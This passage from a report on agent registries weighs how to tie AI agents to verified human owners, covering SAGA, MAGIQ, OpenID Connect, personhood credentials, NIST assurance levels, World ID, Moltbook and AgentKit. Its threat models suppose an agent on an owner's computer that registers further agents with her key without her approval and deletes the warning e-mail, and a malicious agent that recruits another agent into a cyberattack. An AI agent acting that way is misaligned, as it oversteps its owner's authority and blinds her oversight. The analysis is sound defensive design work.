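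A delay would give Alice a chance to catch a registration she never approved. The registrar could tell her about each new entry, hold it for a day, and activate it unless she objects. This would catch the swapped agent and needs no special equipment. But her silence would count as consent, and the delay wouldn't work for an agent she needs the same day.

The notice also has to reach her. An e-mail to the address that identifies her might not, because an agent with permission to delete messages could register a second agent and then remove the warning. One of the agents in SAGA's experiments reads its owner's inbox. A text message would be safer, as long as the agent doesn't have access to her phone too.

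For an ordinary personal agent, the hardware key looks like the best trade-off. It stops what is probably the most likely attack, in which software on the owner's computer uses a key it finds there, and it takes the owner only a second or two per agent. A notice without any delay is worth adding because it requires almost no effort. A fresh face check makes more sense for an agent that can spend large sums or sign contracts. None of these would help if the owner approves whatever the agent asks for.

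### MAGIQ and the certificate authority

*MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) redesigns SAGA to withstand attackers with quantum computers. Its co-authors include two of SAGA's creators, Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru. The redesign has a practical deadline because a draft plan from the US standards agency NIST would deprecate today's main public-key methods by 2030 and disallow them after 2035.

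Registration barely changes. Alice still opens an account in six steps and registers an agent in seven, and the registrar still asks an outside service to verify her. The important difference is that Avizheh and colleagues assume the certificate authority "correctly authenticates entities (including distinguishing humans from bots)".

MAGIQ is supposed to reject a bot earlier than SAGA does, before the bot gets a user certificate. In SAGA, the authority can certify a bot's key, and the registrar is supposed to reject the bot later, when checking with the identity service.

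Other agents see Alice's certificate but never the identity service's answer. If an authority gave user certificates only to people who had passed a human check, Bob's agent could rely on the certificate without trusting the registrar to have checked that Alice is human. It would still need to know the authority's rules, because the certificate contains only an e-mail address and a public key. The authority would also have to keep users and agents separate, since it certifies the agents' connection keys as well as the users' keys.

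But MAGIQ doesn't explain how an authority would tell a human from a bot, and its security proof doesn't cover a bot that has obtained a user certificate. Avizheh and colleagues use a method called universal composability, which compares the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a perfectly trustworthy party carries out every step. The protocol counts as secure if no observer can tell the two apart. Their proof for registration assumes that the user and the registrar are honest and that the certificate authority works as intended.

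MAGIQ also checks Alice only once. Registering each later agent requires her passphrase and signature, as in SAGA. Avizheh and colleagues also assume that trusted hardware protects the software that signs for her, which should make her key harder to copy. This is weaker protection than a key that needs a touch, because the software can still sign without her. MAGIQ uses Alice's key at the start of every session between agents to approve a limit on the number of messages. Her side of this takes 1.55 milliseconds, too little time for her to review the request herself. If the same key required a touch, she would have to approve every session by hand. A designer who wanted to require a touch for registering agents would need to give her a separate key for approving sessions.

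In MAGIQ, the owner's computer takes about 36 seconds to prepare the new type of key for each agent, compared with 15 milliseconds for the owner's part of registration in SAGA. At that rate, a program on one machine could register about 2,400 agents a day, one after another. That would slow down a runaway agent on Alice's laptop, but an attacker could rent more machines, and no human has to be present while the key is prepared.

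The gap matters more in MAGIQ because anyone can verify which agent sent each message and who owns that agent. Avizheh and colleagues describe a malicious agent that asks an honest one to carry out part of a cyberattack. The honest agent's owner can use the signed record to show where the request came from. If software had registered the malicious agent with Alice's passphrase and key, the same record would identify Alice as the person responsible, and she would have to prove that she knew nothing about the agent.

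## Choosing the service that vouches for the human

SAGA and MAGIQ both assume that an outside organisation can tell a human from a bot, but neither explains how. Anyone building a real registry has to choose that organisation, called the identity service. An applicant who has shown a passport and one who has only clicked a "sign in with" button could both be registered as "verified".

Three products require much more than a login. Self Agent ID reads the chip in the owner's passport. According to Self Protocol's developer guide, *Register an Agent*, the owner scans a code with a phone and then holds the passport against the phone, and registration takes 30 to 90 seconds. ClawKey uses a palm scan. According to VeryAI's *ClawKey*, the agent signs a challenge with its own key and receives a web link, which the owner opens to scan a palm. Anyone can then look up whether a verified human owns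 the agent. World, a project formerly called Worldcoin, issues a digital identity called World ID. It photographs a person's face and irises with a device called the Orb and checks whether the same person has enrolled before.

### What each kind of evidence shows

The table describes the usual form of each check. Individual providers may do better or worse.

| Evidence | Living person? | One enrolment per person? | Legal name? | What the registrar learns | Who is excluded |
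|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login through OpenID Connect | No | No | Only if the service checked it | An account number, often a name and e-mail address | People with no account there |
| Social media account | No | No | No | The account name and public profile | People who avoid the platform or whom it has banned |
| E-mail address or phone number | No | No | No | The address or number | People without their own phone, if the registrar insists on one |
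| Identity document with face match | Yes, unless a fake passes | Only if the service compares applicants | Yes | Usually the name and the result, sometimes images | People without documents, or whose faces the software handles badly |
| Passport chip with zero-knowledge proof (Self Agent ID) | Indirectly | Yes, by passport | No | Nationality, age threshold, sanctions result | People without a chipped passport or a suitable phone |
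| Palm scan (ClawKey) | Yes | VeryAI states no limit | No | That a verified human owns the agent | People who cannot or will not give a palm scan |
| Iris scan (World ID) | Yes | Yes | No | That the person passed the scan | People far from an Orb or in a country that has barred it |
| Employer's directory | Indirectly, through hiring | Usually | Yes | Name, job and department | Everyone outside the organisation |
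| National digital identity | Indirectly, when the state issued it | Usually | Usually | Name and often a personal number | Many foreigners, and people without papers |

Even a "yes" in the second column applies only to the moment of the check. Someone who logs in with a national identity card today shows that they have the card and its code, but the state may have last seen the cardholder in person four years ago.

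The cheapest evidence that a user is a distinct human is also the weakest. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) explains that e-mail addresses, phone numbers and even hardware security keys are not scarce enough to show that two users are different people. Software can obtain virtual phone numbers and handle the codes sent to them. The paper cites an estimate that the underground trade in registering accounts was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022. Even the lower figure means that a registrar relying on accounts would face established suppliers of them.

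The passport chip is much harder to fake, but it doesn't show who is holding the passport. Self Protocol calls its procedure biometric verification, yet none of the steps in its guide compares the owner's face with the passport photo, so a thief or a spouse who has the passport could complete them. Someone with two nationalities might also be able to enrol twice.

Self Agent ID and ClawKey have one clear advantage over SAGA. Both require a human to act for each agent and tie the result to that agent's key, whereas SAGA checks Alice only once.

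The employer's directory is probably the best choice for agents inside a company. The company has already met its staff, knows their names and can stop an agent when its owner leaves. But outsiders who deal with the agent have to trust the company's records, and a company could invent an employee.

### How an OpenID Connect login works

Syros and colleagues name OpenID Connect as an example of what SAGA's registrar could use to verify a user. Sakimura, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *OpenID Connect Core 1.0 incorporating errata set 2*, set out the procedure. Suppose Alice opens her account with the registrar by using an account she already has at a company called ExampleID:

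1. The registrar sends Alice's browser to ExampleID with the registrar's own identifier, a return address and a random value called a nonce.
2. ExampleID asks Alice to log in, or finds that she is logged in already.
3. ExampleID obtains her consent to share information with the registrar.
4. ExampleID sends her browser back to the registrar with a code.
5. The registrar sends this code directly to ExampleID and receives an ID token, which is a signed statement about the login.
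6. The registrar checks the token and takes Alice's account number from it.

With invented values and the times written out, the token might contain:

```
iss        https://id.example     the service that issued the token
sub        7731904                Alice's account number there
aud        agent-registrar        the party the token is meant for
auth_time  08:14:22               when Alice last logged in
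iat        10:00:00               when ExampleID issued the token
exp        10:10:00               when the token expires
nonce      k3Vt9xQ2               the random value from step 1
acr        level-2                the kind of login, in agreed terms
```

The registrar checks that the issuer is ExampleID, that the token is meant for the registrar, that it has not expired and that the nonce matches. It also checks the signature, or relies on the encrypted connection if the token came directly from ExampleID. These checks make it very hard for an attacker to forge a token or to reuse one that ExampleID issued for another website.

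But every field concerns an account or a login. The standard defines the "End-User" as a human participant, an assumption that no one tests. ExampleID would issue the same token if a program had typed Alice's password.

The program may not need the password. A registrar can ask ExampleID to confirm an existing login without showing a screen, and many websites do this for convenience. In the example, Alice logged in at 08:14. At 10:00, while she was out for a walk, an agent with control of her browser could open an account with the registrar.

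The registrar can prevent this by setting a maximum age for the login, which forces ExampleID to authenticate her again and report the time. Software that has her password would still get through. The "acr" field could indicate a stronger kind of login, but Sakimura and colleagues leave the meaning of its values to the parties, except for "0". That value indicates no confidence that the same person is there, and services should not accept it for anything worth money.

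VeryAI also warns that bots can automate logins through OAuth, the protocol that OpenID Connect builds on. ClawKey still uses an OAuth login to report the result of its own palm scan. This is reasonable because OAuth only transmits the evidence that the palm scan provides.

### What SAGA would have to add

An ordinary ID token has no standard field for recording that a living person passed a check on a given date. The OpenID Foundation (2024) explains in an extension to the standard that the "acr" field suits information about the login, while assurance about a person's details needs a separate representation. *OpenID Identity Assurance Schema Definition 1.0* (Lodderstedt, Fett and colleagues, 2024) provides a format that lets a service send, for example, a verified name together with how it verified the name and under which rules.

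A registrar that wanted to use OpenID Connect for SAGA's human check would need at least the following:

- **A result for the human check**, with its method and date. The registrar and the service would have to agree on what counts as passing.
- **A fresh login**, so that software cannot use a session that is already open.
- **A link to Alice's signing key.** The registrar could compute the nonce from her public key and a random value. Because ExampleID copies the nonce into the signed token, the token would then show which key the login was for.
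- **A promise of one account per person**, if the registrar wants uniqueness. Sakimura and colleagues expressly allow for users with several accounts at one service.
- **A lasting record** of the service's name, Alice's account number there, and the method and date of the check.

The format does not establish whether ExampleID's check is any good. An international version of the standard, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — OpenID identity assurance 1.0*, deliberately leaves legal and commercial matters to each deployment. The registrar therefore needs a contract with the service as well as a data format.

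*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), another extension, proposes fields for an agent's type, model, version and provider, and a way to trace authority from a user through several agents. This would help Bob's agent find out what is calling it. The name could still mislead a designer, because the extension would not show that the user at the start of the chain was human.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

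A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Bob is colour-blind. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is which.

Bob holds one ball in each hand and puts them behind his back. He either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again, and Alice tells him whether he swapped. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Bob can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

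Practical systems replace the twenty rounds with a single message that anyone can check. In Self Agent ID, the owner's phone reads the signed data on the passport chip and produces a proof of a statement such as "this is a valid passport and its holder is over 18". A program on a blockchain checks the proof and creates the agent's entry. The name, photo and passport number stay on the phone.

A system of this kind can also compute a code from the passport to catch people who register twice. The same passport always gives the same code, but working out the passport from the code is meant to be impractical.

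The registry still receives some personal information. Self Protocol stores the owner's nationality, age threshold and US sanctions result on the blockchain, where anyone can read them. A registrar that only needs to know that a human is responsible has no use for the nationality. It should avoid publishing it if it can, because nationality might be enough to identify someone who is one of three Icelanders active in a small market.

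The proof also doesn't make the underlying evidence stronger. If a thief holds Alice's passport against a phone, the phone will still produce a valid proof.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which let people show online services that they are human without revealing who they are. The proposal builds on anonymous credentials, which date from the 1980s, and on earlier proof-of-personhood systems. It has two requirements. First, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, with an expiry date or regular rechecks. Second, the holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together.

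The second requirement goes further than OpenID Connect, because the issuer of a personhood credential would not see where Alice logs in. With OpenID Connect, ExampleID can give Alice a different account number for each website, which stops the websites from matching their records, but ExampleID still sees where she logs in.

This works rather well for an agent registry. Alice might be "person 81" at one registrar and "person 307" at another. The first registrar can see that all her agents belong to person 81, count them, and suspend her if one of them causes harm and she does nothing about it. She cannot return under a new name, because her credential would produce the same pseudonym. Adler and colleagues describe a hypothetical marketplace, TradeHub, that uses credentials this way to distinguish AI assistants that have a real person behind them from those whose supposed users may not exist.

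The drawback is that nobody can sue person 81. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that legal claims against an agent's owner depend on identifying the owner, which the credential alone does not do. The second registrar also cannot find out that the first one banned her.

A separate body could hold the legal names and release one on a court's order, but then somebody could connect the pseudonym to the person, which the definition rules out. A registrar therefore has to choose between keeping people pseudonymous and letting a court identify them. A pseudonym is enough if the main worry is one party posing as many, but if agents can empty bank accounts, victims will want the legal name of the person behind the agent.

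Adler and colleagues based the credential on AI's inability in 2024 to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Issuers therefore need some evidence from the physical world, such as a visit or a passport that someone once collected in person. The credential is evidence only about the person who received it, and that person could lend or sell it.

### How much assurance to require

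The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, define three identity assurance levels (IALs) for linking an online applicant to a real person. A registrar can use these levels in a contract.

| Level | What it involves | What it is designed to limit |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of identity evidence, checked remotely or on site | Automated enrolment and made-up identities |
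| IAL2 | Stronger or additional evidence, and a stricter check that it belongs to the applicant | Targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents |
| IAL3 | A session with a trained member of staff on site, and a biometric | Advanced forgery and deception |

Software that registers itself is automated enrolment, so IAL1 looks like a sensible minimum for an ordinary calendar agent. An agent that can move money justifies IAL2. IAL3 would be excessive for most personal agents, although a registrar might want it for one that can control a dam or sign large contracts. The contract with the verification service should state which edition of the guidelines applies, because the 2017 edition required no identity check at IAL1.

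The levels do not indicate whether a person has only one account. NIST lets a provider give one person several accounts, as long as it tracks which accounts belong together. A registrar that limits agents per person, or uses something like World's AgentKit to let websites set such limits, has to ask for that information separately. The levels also do not cover strong checks that establish no legal identity, such as an iris scan without a name.

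NIST (2025) lists controls against deepfakes among the main changes to its guidelines since 2017. According to the guidelines, all remote checks, including live video calls with a member of staff, are vulnerable in some way to an attacker who feeds forged video into the connection between the camera and the service. Providers must look for signs of a fake camera and analyse the video for tampering, but NIST does not consider these measures sufficient against every attack.

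For remote biometrics, NIST requires that fewer than 7% of impostor attempts succeed in testing. At a rate just below 7%, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. A registrar should therefore ask how many attempts the service allows, as well as which level it meets.

### People the check turns away

A stricter check also turns away more real people. NIST allows automated document checks to reject up to 10% of genuine documents, and face matching to reject up to 1% of genuine applicants. If 100,000 honest people applied to a service that barely met both limits, it would reject 10,000 at the document stage and another 900 at the face match. Many would succeed on a second try or with help, but a registrar that offers neither would lose about 11% of its honest users. Error rates for any demographic group may be up to a quarter higher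 than the overall rate.

Searching for duplicates causes errors of its own. NIST allows one false alarm in every 1,000 searches, so a service with a million new applicants could wrongly flag 1,000 of them as already enrolled. A twin, for example, could be mistaken for a sibling who has already enrolled. The guidelines require a person to review the match before the provider can refuse anyone because of it.

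Some people cannot start verification because they lack the usual proof of identity. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. NIST recommends trusted referees, trained staff who help people without the usual evidence, and also suggests letting applicants bring someone to vouch for them. Its examples of people who may need a referee include homeless people, people with disabilities and victims of identity theft.

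This costs money, and a dishonest applicant may try to use it too. It still seems worth having wherever registration controls access to something important, though a hobby site for agents can reasonably do without it.

### Regulators and World ID

World ID offers the strongest uniqueness check in the comparison, but regulators have repeatedly stopped it. Their objections were mostly about consent and data handling, not about whether the scan can tell people apart.

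Colombia's competition regulator ordered the "immediate and permanent" closure of World in October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. World had opened its largest store in Bogotá less than two months earlier. heise online's *Data protection violation* reports that the regulator thought the cryptocurrency World gave participants for their scans had influenced their decision, and that World had not clearly explained what it would do with the data.

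According to BitPinas' *Why the NPC Ordered World to Stop Iris Scans in PH*, the Philippine privacy regulator doubted that the scan was necessary because turning up in person could already show that someone was not a bot. It also found no technical proof of World's claim that its Orb deletes biometric data within seconds. Turning up in person does show that someone is human, but the same person could enrol five times at five different offices. A registrar that only needs to know that someone is human, not that they are enrolling for the first time, can skip the iris scan.

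In Germany, the Bavarian data protection authority ordered World to introduce a deletion procedure that complies with European law, and World appealed (Euronews, 2024). World replied that the decision concerned an old practice of keeping scanned irises in a database (Biometric Update, *World does not comply with GDPR says German regulator*). It now encrypts each iris code and splits it into three pieces. This should make a breach less harmful, but it doesn't address Colombia's complaint that payment distorted consent.

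Deletion is a problem for any uniqueness check. If the service erases everything about Alice's iris, she will look like a new person when she comes back a month later, so the service has to keep some data to recognise her. A registrar that depends on uniqueness should ask how the service handles this, and might refuse a second enrolment for some time after a deletion.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator told Worldcoin to stop all scanning of faces and irises, according to BCLP's *Worldcoin directed by HK data privacy regulator to cease operations*. Spain's High Court upheld a temporary ban in March 2024, according to CADE's *Privacy concerns force Worldcoin to erase iris scan data*. Biometric Update's *Thailand shuts down World iris scanning operation, orders deletion of biometrics* reported in November 2025 that Thailand had ordered the deletion of data from 1.2 million people. Some governments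 have lifted earlier restrictions, so a ban may be temporary. But while each ban lasted, a registrar that accepted only World ID would have had to turn away new owners there through no fault of their own.

### Depending on the service

A registrar can lose its identity service for reasons other than a ban. Suppose ExampleID discovers that software was passing its face check from March to May. SAGA's registrar keeps no record of the check, so it would have to recheck all owners or none. If it recorded the service, method and date of each check, it could ask only the affected owners to verify again.

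A breach is worse when the stolen data is biometric, because Alice can't change her palm the way she can change a password. The registrar can avoid adding to the damage by not holding a copy of her passport. It needs only the result of the check, a pseudonym, and perhaps her name. NIST requires providers to tell their users about a breach, and the registrar's contract should require the provider to tell the registrar too.

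The service may also change its terms. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer can choose which uses to support, and that it may become less trustworthy as its staff change. It could also issue false credentials for its own benefit. Governments set conditions too. In India, private companies have to apply before they can identify people through Aadhaar, the national identity system. A registrar should create its own identifier for each owner instead of using the service's account number as the main record, or it will struggle to switch services later.

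If the service closes, NIST's rules require it to terminate its accounts and delete personal information in line with its retention policy. A registrar that had relied on the service to keep the legal names might then be unable to trace its entries to anyone.

#### One service or several

Accepting a single service keeps the rules simple and gives the best chance of enforcing one enrolment per person. Accepting several lets more people enrol and leaves the registrar with alternatives when one fails. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers because then no single organisation controls who counts as a person.

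The disadvantage of accepting several services is that one person can enrol with each of them and register more agents. If a registrar accepts four services, each of which enrols a person once, and allows five agents per enrolment, one person can register twenty agents. This may be acceptable, since twenty is still a limit. The registrar could lower it by linking enrolments that share a legal name, but only for services that reveal one.

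Attackers will choose whichever service is easiest to fool, so a registrar that accepts either an iris scan or a phone number is only as secure as the phone number check. NIST's rule for providers that offer several ways to prove identity is that the options should give comparable assurance overall. A registrar could apply the same rule to its services, or it could show the verification method on each entry and give fewer permissions to agents registered through weaker methods.

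For a public registry of personal agents, two or three services of similar strength seem better than one. A passport proof and a national digital identity would be a reasonable pair, with a staffed alternative for people who have neither. Company registries can usually rely on the employer's directory alone.

#### During an outage

How much an outage matters depends on when the registrar calls the service. In SAGA, an outage would stop new users from opening accounts, but existing users could still register agents. With ClawKey, nobody could register a new agent until the service came back.

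If the verification service is offline, the registrar could refuse new registrations, switch to another service, or accept provisional entries. It should not waive the check. Adler and colleagues note that attackers may try to knock an issuer offline, and a registrar that admitted everyone during an outage would give them a good reason to do so. A provisional entry is safer if other agents can see that it is provisional, it carries few permissions, and it expires after a few days. Refusing is simpler for a registry where a day's delay does little harm.

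Existing entries need different treatment, because an outage is no evidence against their owners. Self Agent ID's proofs last for 365 days by default, or until the passport expires if that is sooner, and the owner then has to scan the passport again. If the service were down when a proof expired, the agent could lose its standing. Self Protocol's software can warn owners 30 days ahead, which should give them time to renew despite most outages, and a registrar could add a short grace period.

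After a proof expires, Self Protocol also keeps the record that a human once verified the agent, and it lets a relying service check separately whether the proof is still current. A concert ticket website could then require a current proof, while Bob's calendar agent might accept one that expired last week.

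## Limiting how many agents one person can register

A human check does not limit how many agents one person can register. Alice could pass it once and then register five hundred agents to praise her restaurant.

The obvious remedy is to cap how many agents one person may have in the registry. To enforce the cap, the registrar has to detect when two accounts belong to the same person. Suppose it allows three agents per account and checks only that each applicant is human. Alice can open ten accounts with different e-mail addresses, pass the same face check each time, and register thirty agents. A uniqueness check would stop her from opening the second account.

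SAGA does not check whether a person already has an account or cap how many accounts one person can open, and none of the eight attacks that Syros and colleagues ran involves a person who opens several accounts. They define a user as someone who should run only one instance of an agent on each device, such as one calendar agent per laptop. But the registrar checks only that the combination of device name, internet address and port is not already in use, and the user chooses the device name and port.

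### How agents joined Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, had a cap on paper. Matt Schlicht launched the site in late January 2026. To join, a person told an agent to read an instruction file on the site, and the agent did almost everything else. Playbooks' *moltbook skill* preserves an early copy of the file, and Hashgraph Online's *Moltbook Registration* describes the same procedure for developers:

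1. The agent sends Moltbook a name and a description.
2. Moltbook returns an API key (a secret string that the agent includes with every later request), a claim link and a short code such as "reef-X4B2".
3. Moltbook lists the agent as "pending_claim".
4. The agent sends the claim link to its human.
5. The human opens the link and posts the code publicly on X.
6. Moltbook marks the agent as claimed and shows the owner's X handle on its profile.

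According to Hashgraph Online, Moltbook returns the error "Agent not yet claimed" in response to the agent's requests until the last step. A person is therefore needed to activate an agent, but not to create its entry.

Posting a code shows only that someone, possibly an agent, controls an X account. The early file presents "One bot per X account" as a defence against spam, but one person can register more agents by opening more X accounts.

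Some owners may have created extra X accounts to register more agents. Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined 18,651 X accounts that owned agents. Of these, 30.9% had no followers, and another 6.7% had a handle made of five letters and eight digits, a pattern typical of automatic account creation. Li treats accounts without followers as probably disposable, although many real people have no followers on X. The agents' names suggest multiple registrations more strongly. Among 22,020 early agents, 31% belonged to groups of three or more that shared a base name, and the largest group, "coalition_node", had 167 members. If one person ran that whole group and Moltbook enforced its rule of one agent per X account, that person had 167 X accounts.

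### What the ratio of 88 to 1 measures

The ratio of 88 agents per human comes from the cloud security company Wiz, whose researchers got into Moltbook's exposed database a few days after launch. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 owners. Moltbook had no rate limit on registration, so anyone could have added millions of agents with a simple loop.

The ratio probably doesn't show how many agents each person vouched for. Agents were registered before people claimed them, so the 1.5 million could include agents that nobody claimed. The owner records contained X handles, which suggests that they covered people who had claimed an agent. If Moltbook enforced one agent per X account, and each owner had one account, 17,000 owners could have claimed at most 17,000 agents, or 1.1% of the total.

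One researcher may also have created much of the total. The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All* reports that Gal Nagli, Wiz's head of threat exposure, registered about 500,000 of the agents. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, reports that Nagli said he had directed his AI agent to register 1 million. Removing these registrations changes the ratio a great deal.

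| Entries attributed to Nagli | Entries left | Entries per owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 88 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 29 |

Even 29 agents per account may be far too high if only active agents are counted. Li's data include 22,020 agents that were active by February 5 and 55,932 by February 10. There were between 1.2 and 3.0 active agents per account, depending on which of these groups the 18,651 owner accounts belong to.

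Later counts also suggest that most entries were idle. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces a homepage that advertised more than 2.8 million agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents, roughly 7% of that total.

An earlier version of Li's paper, however, states that one human account could control hundreds of agents and that Moltbook had no way to detect this. Moltbook may not have enforced its rule, or one person may have held the keys to many agents claimed through different X accounts. Either would mean that some owners ran large numbers of agents. The ratio is good evidence that Moltbook needed a rate limit on registration, but weak evidence of how many agents the typical owner had.

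A registrar that lets agents start their own registration can avoid this confusion by publishing separate counts of pending and claimed agents. It should also delete pending entries after a few days and limit how many can come from one internet address.

### Why a cap also needs limits on activity

The clearest case of one party posing as several on Moltbook involved only four agents. Li found that they posted 131,399 comments, 32.4% of all the comments collected up to then, almost all of them on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that a single person controlled all four. Their comments varied more in text than other agents' comments did, which is evidence against a single controller, but one person could have used several sets of instructions.

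A cap of five agents per person would have allowed all of this. The busiest of the four posted 46,074 comments. The early sign-up file lists a limit of 50 comments an hour, or 1,200 a day, so Moltbook either had not yet introduced that limit or did not enforce it.

A registry therefore needs to limit what each person's agents do, as well as how many there are. The limit on what they do should apply to all of a person's agents combined. Otherwise Alice can double her allowance by registering a second agent, as she can with SAGA's one-time keys.

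### What Moltbook changed

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Meta executive Vishal Shah described it as a registry "where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" in an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. His description sounds much stricter than the procedure Wiz had examined.

Moltbook tightened its sign-up. In a later copy of the instruction file, which LM Studio hosts, the owner must confirm an e-mail address before posting the code on X. The owner can then log in to a dashboard and replace a lost API key. This helps owners keep control of their agents, but it adds almost nothing as a human check because an e-mail address is even easier to get than an X account.

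The later file also sets tighter limits on activity:

| | First 24 hours | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1 every 2 hours | 1 every 30 minutes |
| Comments | 20 a day | 50 a day |
| Private messages | None | Allowed |

With a limit of 50 comments a day each, the four busy agents could have posted at most 200 comments on February 5 instead of more than 100,000. But Moltbook applies these limits per API key, and each agent has its own key, so someone with a hundred agents could still post 5,000 comments a day.

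Moltbook also added a test to check that an agent is software. Before a post appears, the agent may have to solve an arithmetic problem in garbled text within five minutes. In the file's example, a lobster swims at twenty metres and slows by five, so the answer is 15. According to the file, only real AI agents can pass, though a patient human could also work out the answer. The test should stop crude scripts, but it wouldn't stop one person from running a hundred capable agents, since they would all pass.

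Moltbook still linked agents to X accounts after the sale. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) report in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* that a human must claim each agent through an X account, and that 97% of the 181,946 agents in their data show an owner's handle. In August 2026 they looked up 1,494 of these handles to invite owners to take part in their research. About one in seven (213) no longer led to a live account, because X had suspended the account or the owner had renamed or deleted it.

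The later sign-up file and the description by Lai and colleagues include no check that the owner is a living person, or that two X accounts belong to different people. Moltbook does not verify the agents either. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which uses data up to March 29, notes that nobody can tell from the site whether an agent runs on its own or a human operates it. "Verified" in Shah's message seems to mean that somebody controlled an e-mail address and an X account.

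### Counting use per person with AgentKit

AgentKit, which World launched in March 2026, lets people link their agents to their World ID. World issues an ID only after checking that the person has not enrolled before, so a website can limit what each person gets in total, however many agents they have.

World released AgentKit alongside x402, a standard built by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets agents pay without a human approving each payment. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, the engineer explains that x402 lets any agent with a wallet buy access without checking who operates the agent, so agents with enough money could buy every ticket to a concert. The engineer also says Moltbook directly influenced the design, because some people there posed as bots and others ran large networks of them.

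According to Unchained, Alice needs a World ID, the World App and a supported agent such as Claude Code or OpenClaw. She connects her proof of being human through an interface called ToolRouter, generates an API key and links the agent. The website checks that the agent acts for a verified human and applies its limit to that human.

World demonstrated this by selling 500 hats with the slogan "Human in the Loop", limited to one per verified person. The agents found the shop with a search tool, navigated its pages, applied a discount and placed the orders. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom bought all 500. Unchained reports that creating extra agents did not let anyone buy extra hats.

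The sale is decent evidence that the parts work together, because a per-person limit worked in an ordinary online shop where agents did the buying, in at least four countries.

The hat sale is poor evidence about determined attackers, because few people would go to much trouble for a second hat. They would try harder for a second concert ticket that resells for $400 more than its price. If a reseller had persuaded nine friends to lend their World IDs, the shop would have recorded ten buyers, each within the limit. World also chose the product and ran the sale, and it published the number of hats sold but not how many attempts were refused or how many honest buyers were turned away. World could learn more by offering a $10,000 prize to anyone who obtains two of an item limited to one per person, and publishing how the winners did it.

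The engineer argues that payment makes abuse more expensive but cannot show that two buyers are different people, and expects ticket sales to need both payment and proof of a human. World stands to benefit from this conclusion, but it seems right. At $1 per agent, Alice's five hundred admiring agents would cost her $500, which a restaurant might be willing to spend on advertising.

The engineer also says that future versions will accept other evidence, such as passports with a chip. More people could then take part, but someone with both an iris scan and a passport might count as two people unless World links the scan to the passport.

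Limiting how much each person can use a service is often better than capping how many agents they can register. Alice can then have twelve agents for twelve purposes and still get only one vote, one ticket or one review. But a usage limit protects only the services that apply it. A registry cap also limits what someone can do with a borrowed or stolen account on other services.

### How much a cap helps

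A registrar can make a rough estimate of how many agents with no responsible human its rules would let in:

```
N = c × (H × q + A × p)
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | agents with no responsible human |
| c | the cap on agents per account |
| H | the number of real owners |
| q | the share of owners who lend their accounts or lose control of them |
| A | the number of applications made by software |
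| p | the share of those applications that the human check wrongly accepts |

The part in brackets is the number of bad accounts. Multiplying it by the cap gives the most agents those accounts can register.

This illustrative example uses Moltbook's 17,000 owners for H and its ratio of 88 for the higher cap, but the other figures are invented. Suppose 1% of owners lend or lose their accounts, and software makes 20,000 applications, of which the check wrongly accepts 0.5%. That gives 170 + 100 = 270 bad accounts.

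| Rules | Bad accounts | Agents with no responsible human |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 88 | 270 | 23,760 |
| Cap of 3 | 270 | 810 |
| Cap of 3, half as many wrong acceptances | 220 | 660 |
| Cap of 3, half as many lent or lost accounts | 185 | 555 |

Lowering the cap from 88 to 3 removes almost 97% of these agents. Halving the check's error rate at a cap of 3 removes only another 150, because a better check doesn't stop real people from lending or losing their accounts. With the cap still at 88, the registrar could have no more than nine bad accounts to get down to 810 agents, which seems unrealistic. A registrar with a generous cap should therefore probably lower it before paying for a better human check.

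The formula overstates the cap's benefit because it treats the number of applications as fixed. An attacker who still wants 23,760 agents under a cap of 3 needs 7,920 accounts. If 170 of those are lent or lost accounts, the attacker has to get the other 7,750 with software, which takes 1.55 million applications at an acceptance rate of 0.5%. This might not take long on a site with no rate limit. Nagli told Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that he could register a million agents in minutes. A human check would slow down each application, but the registrar should also limit repeated attempts or charge for them.

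An error rate of 0.5% may be optimistic too. At about 7%, NIST's upper limit for remote biometrics, the same 20,000 applications would produce 1,400 bad accounts instead of 100, and the cap of 3 would let in 4,710 agents.

A lower cap could also increase account lending. Someone who needs ten agents for honest reasons but is allowed only three will be tempted to borrow accounts from three friends. The registry would then list the wrong person for seven of the ten agents.

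### Companies and people who need many agents

Under a cap of three agents per person, a company that runs 200 would need 67 employees to register them all, and a manager in a hurry would probably use the names of people who know nothing about the agents. Treating the whole company as one person would be far too strict. Exempting companies would make the cap easy to evade, since in many countries anyone can set up a company online for a small fee.

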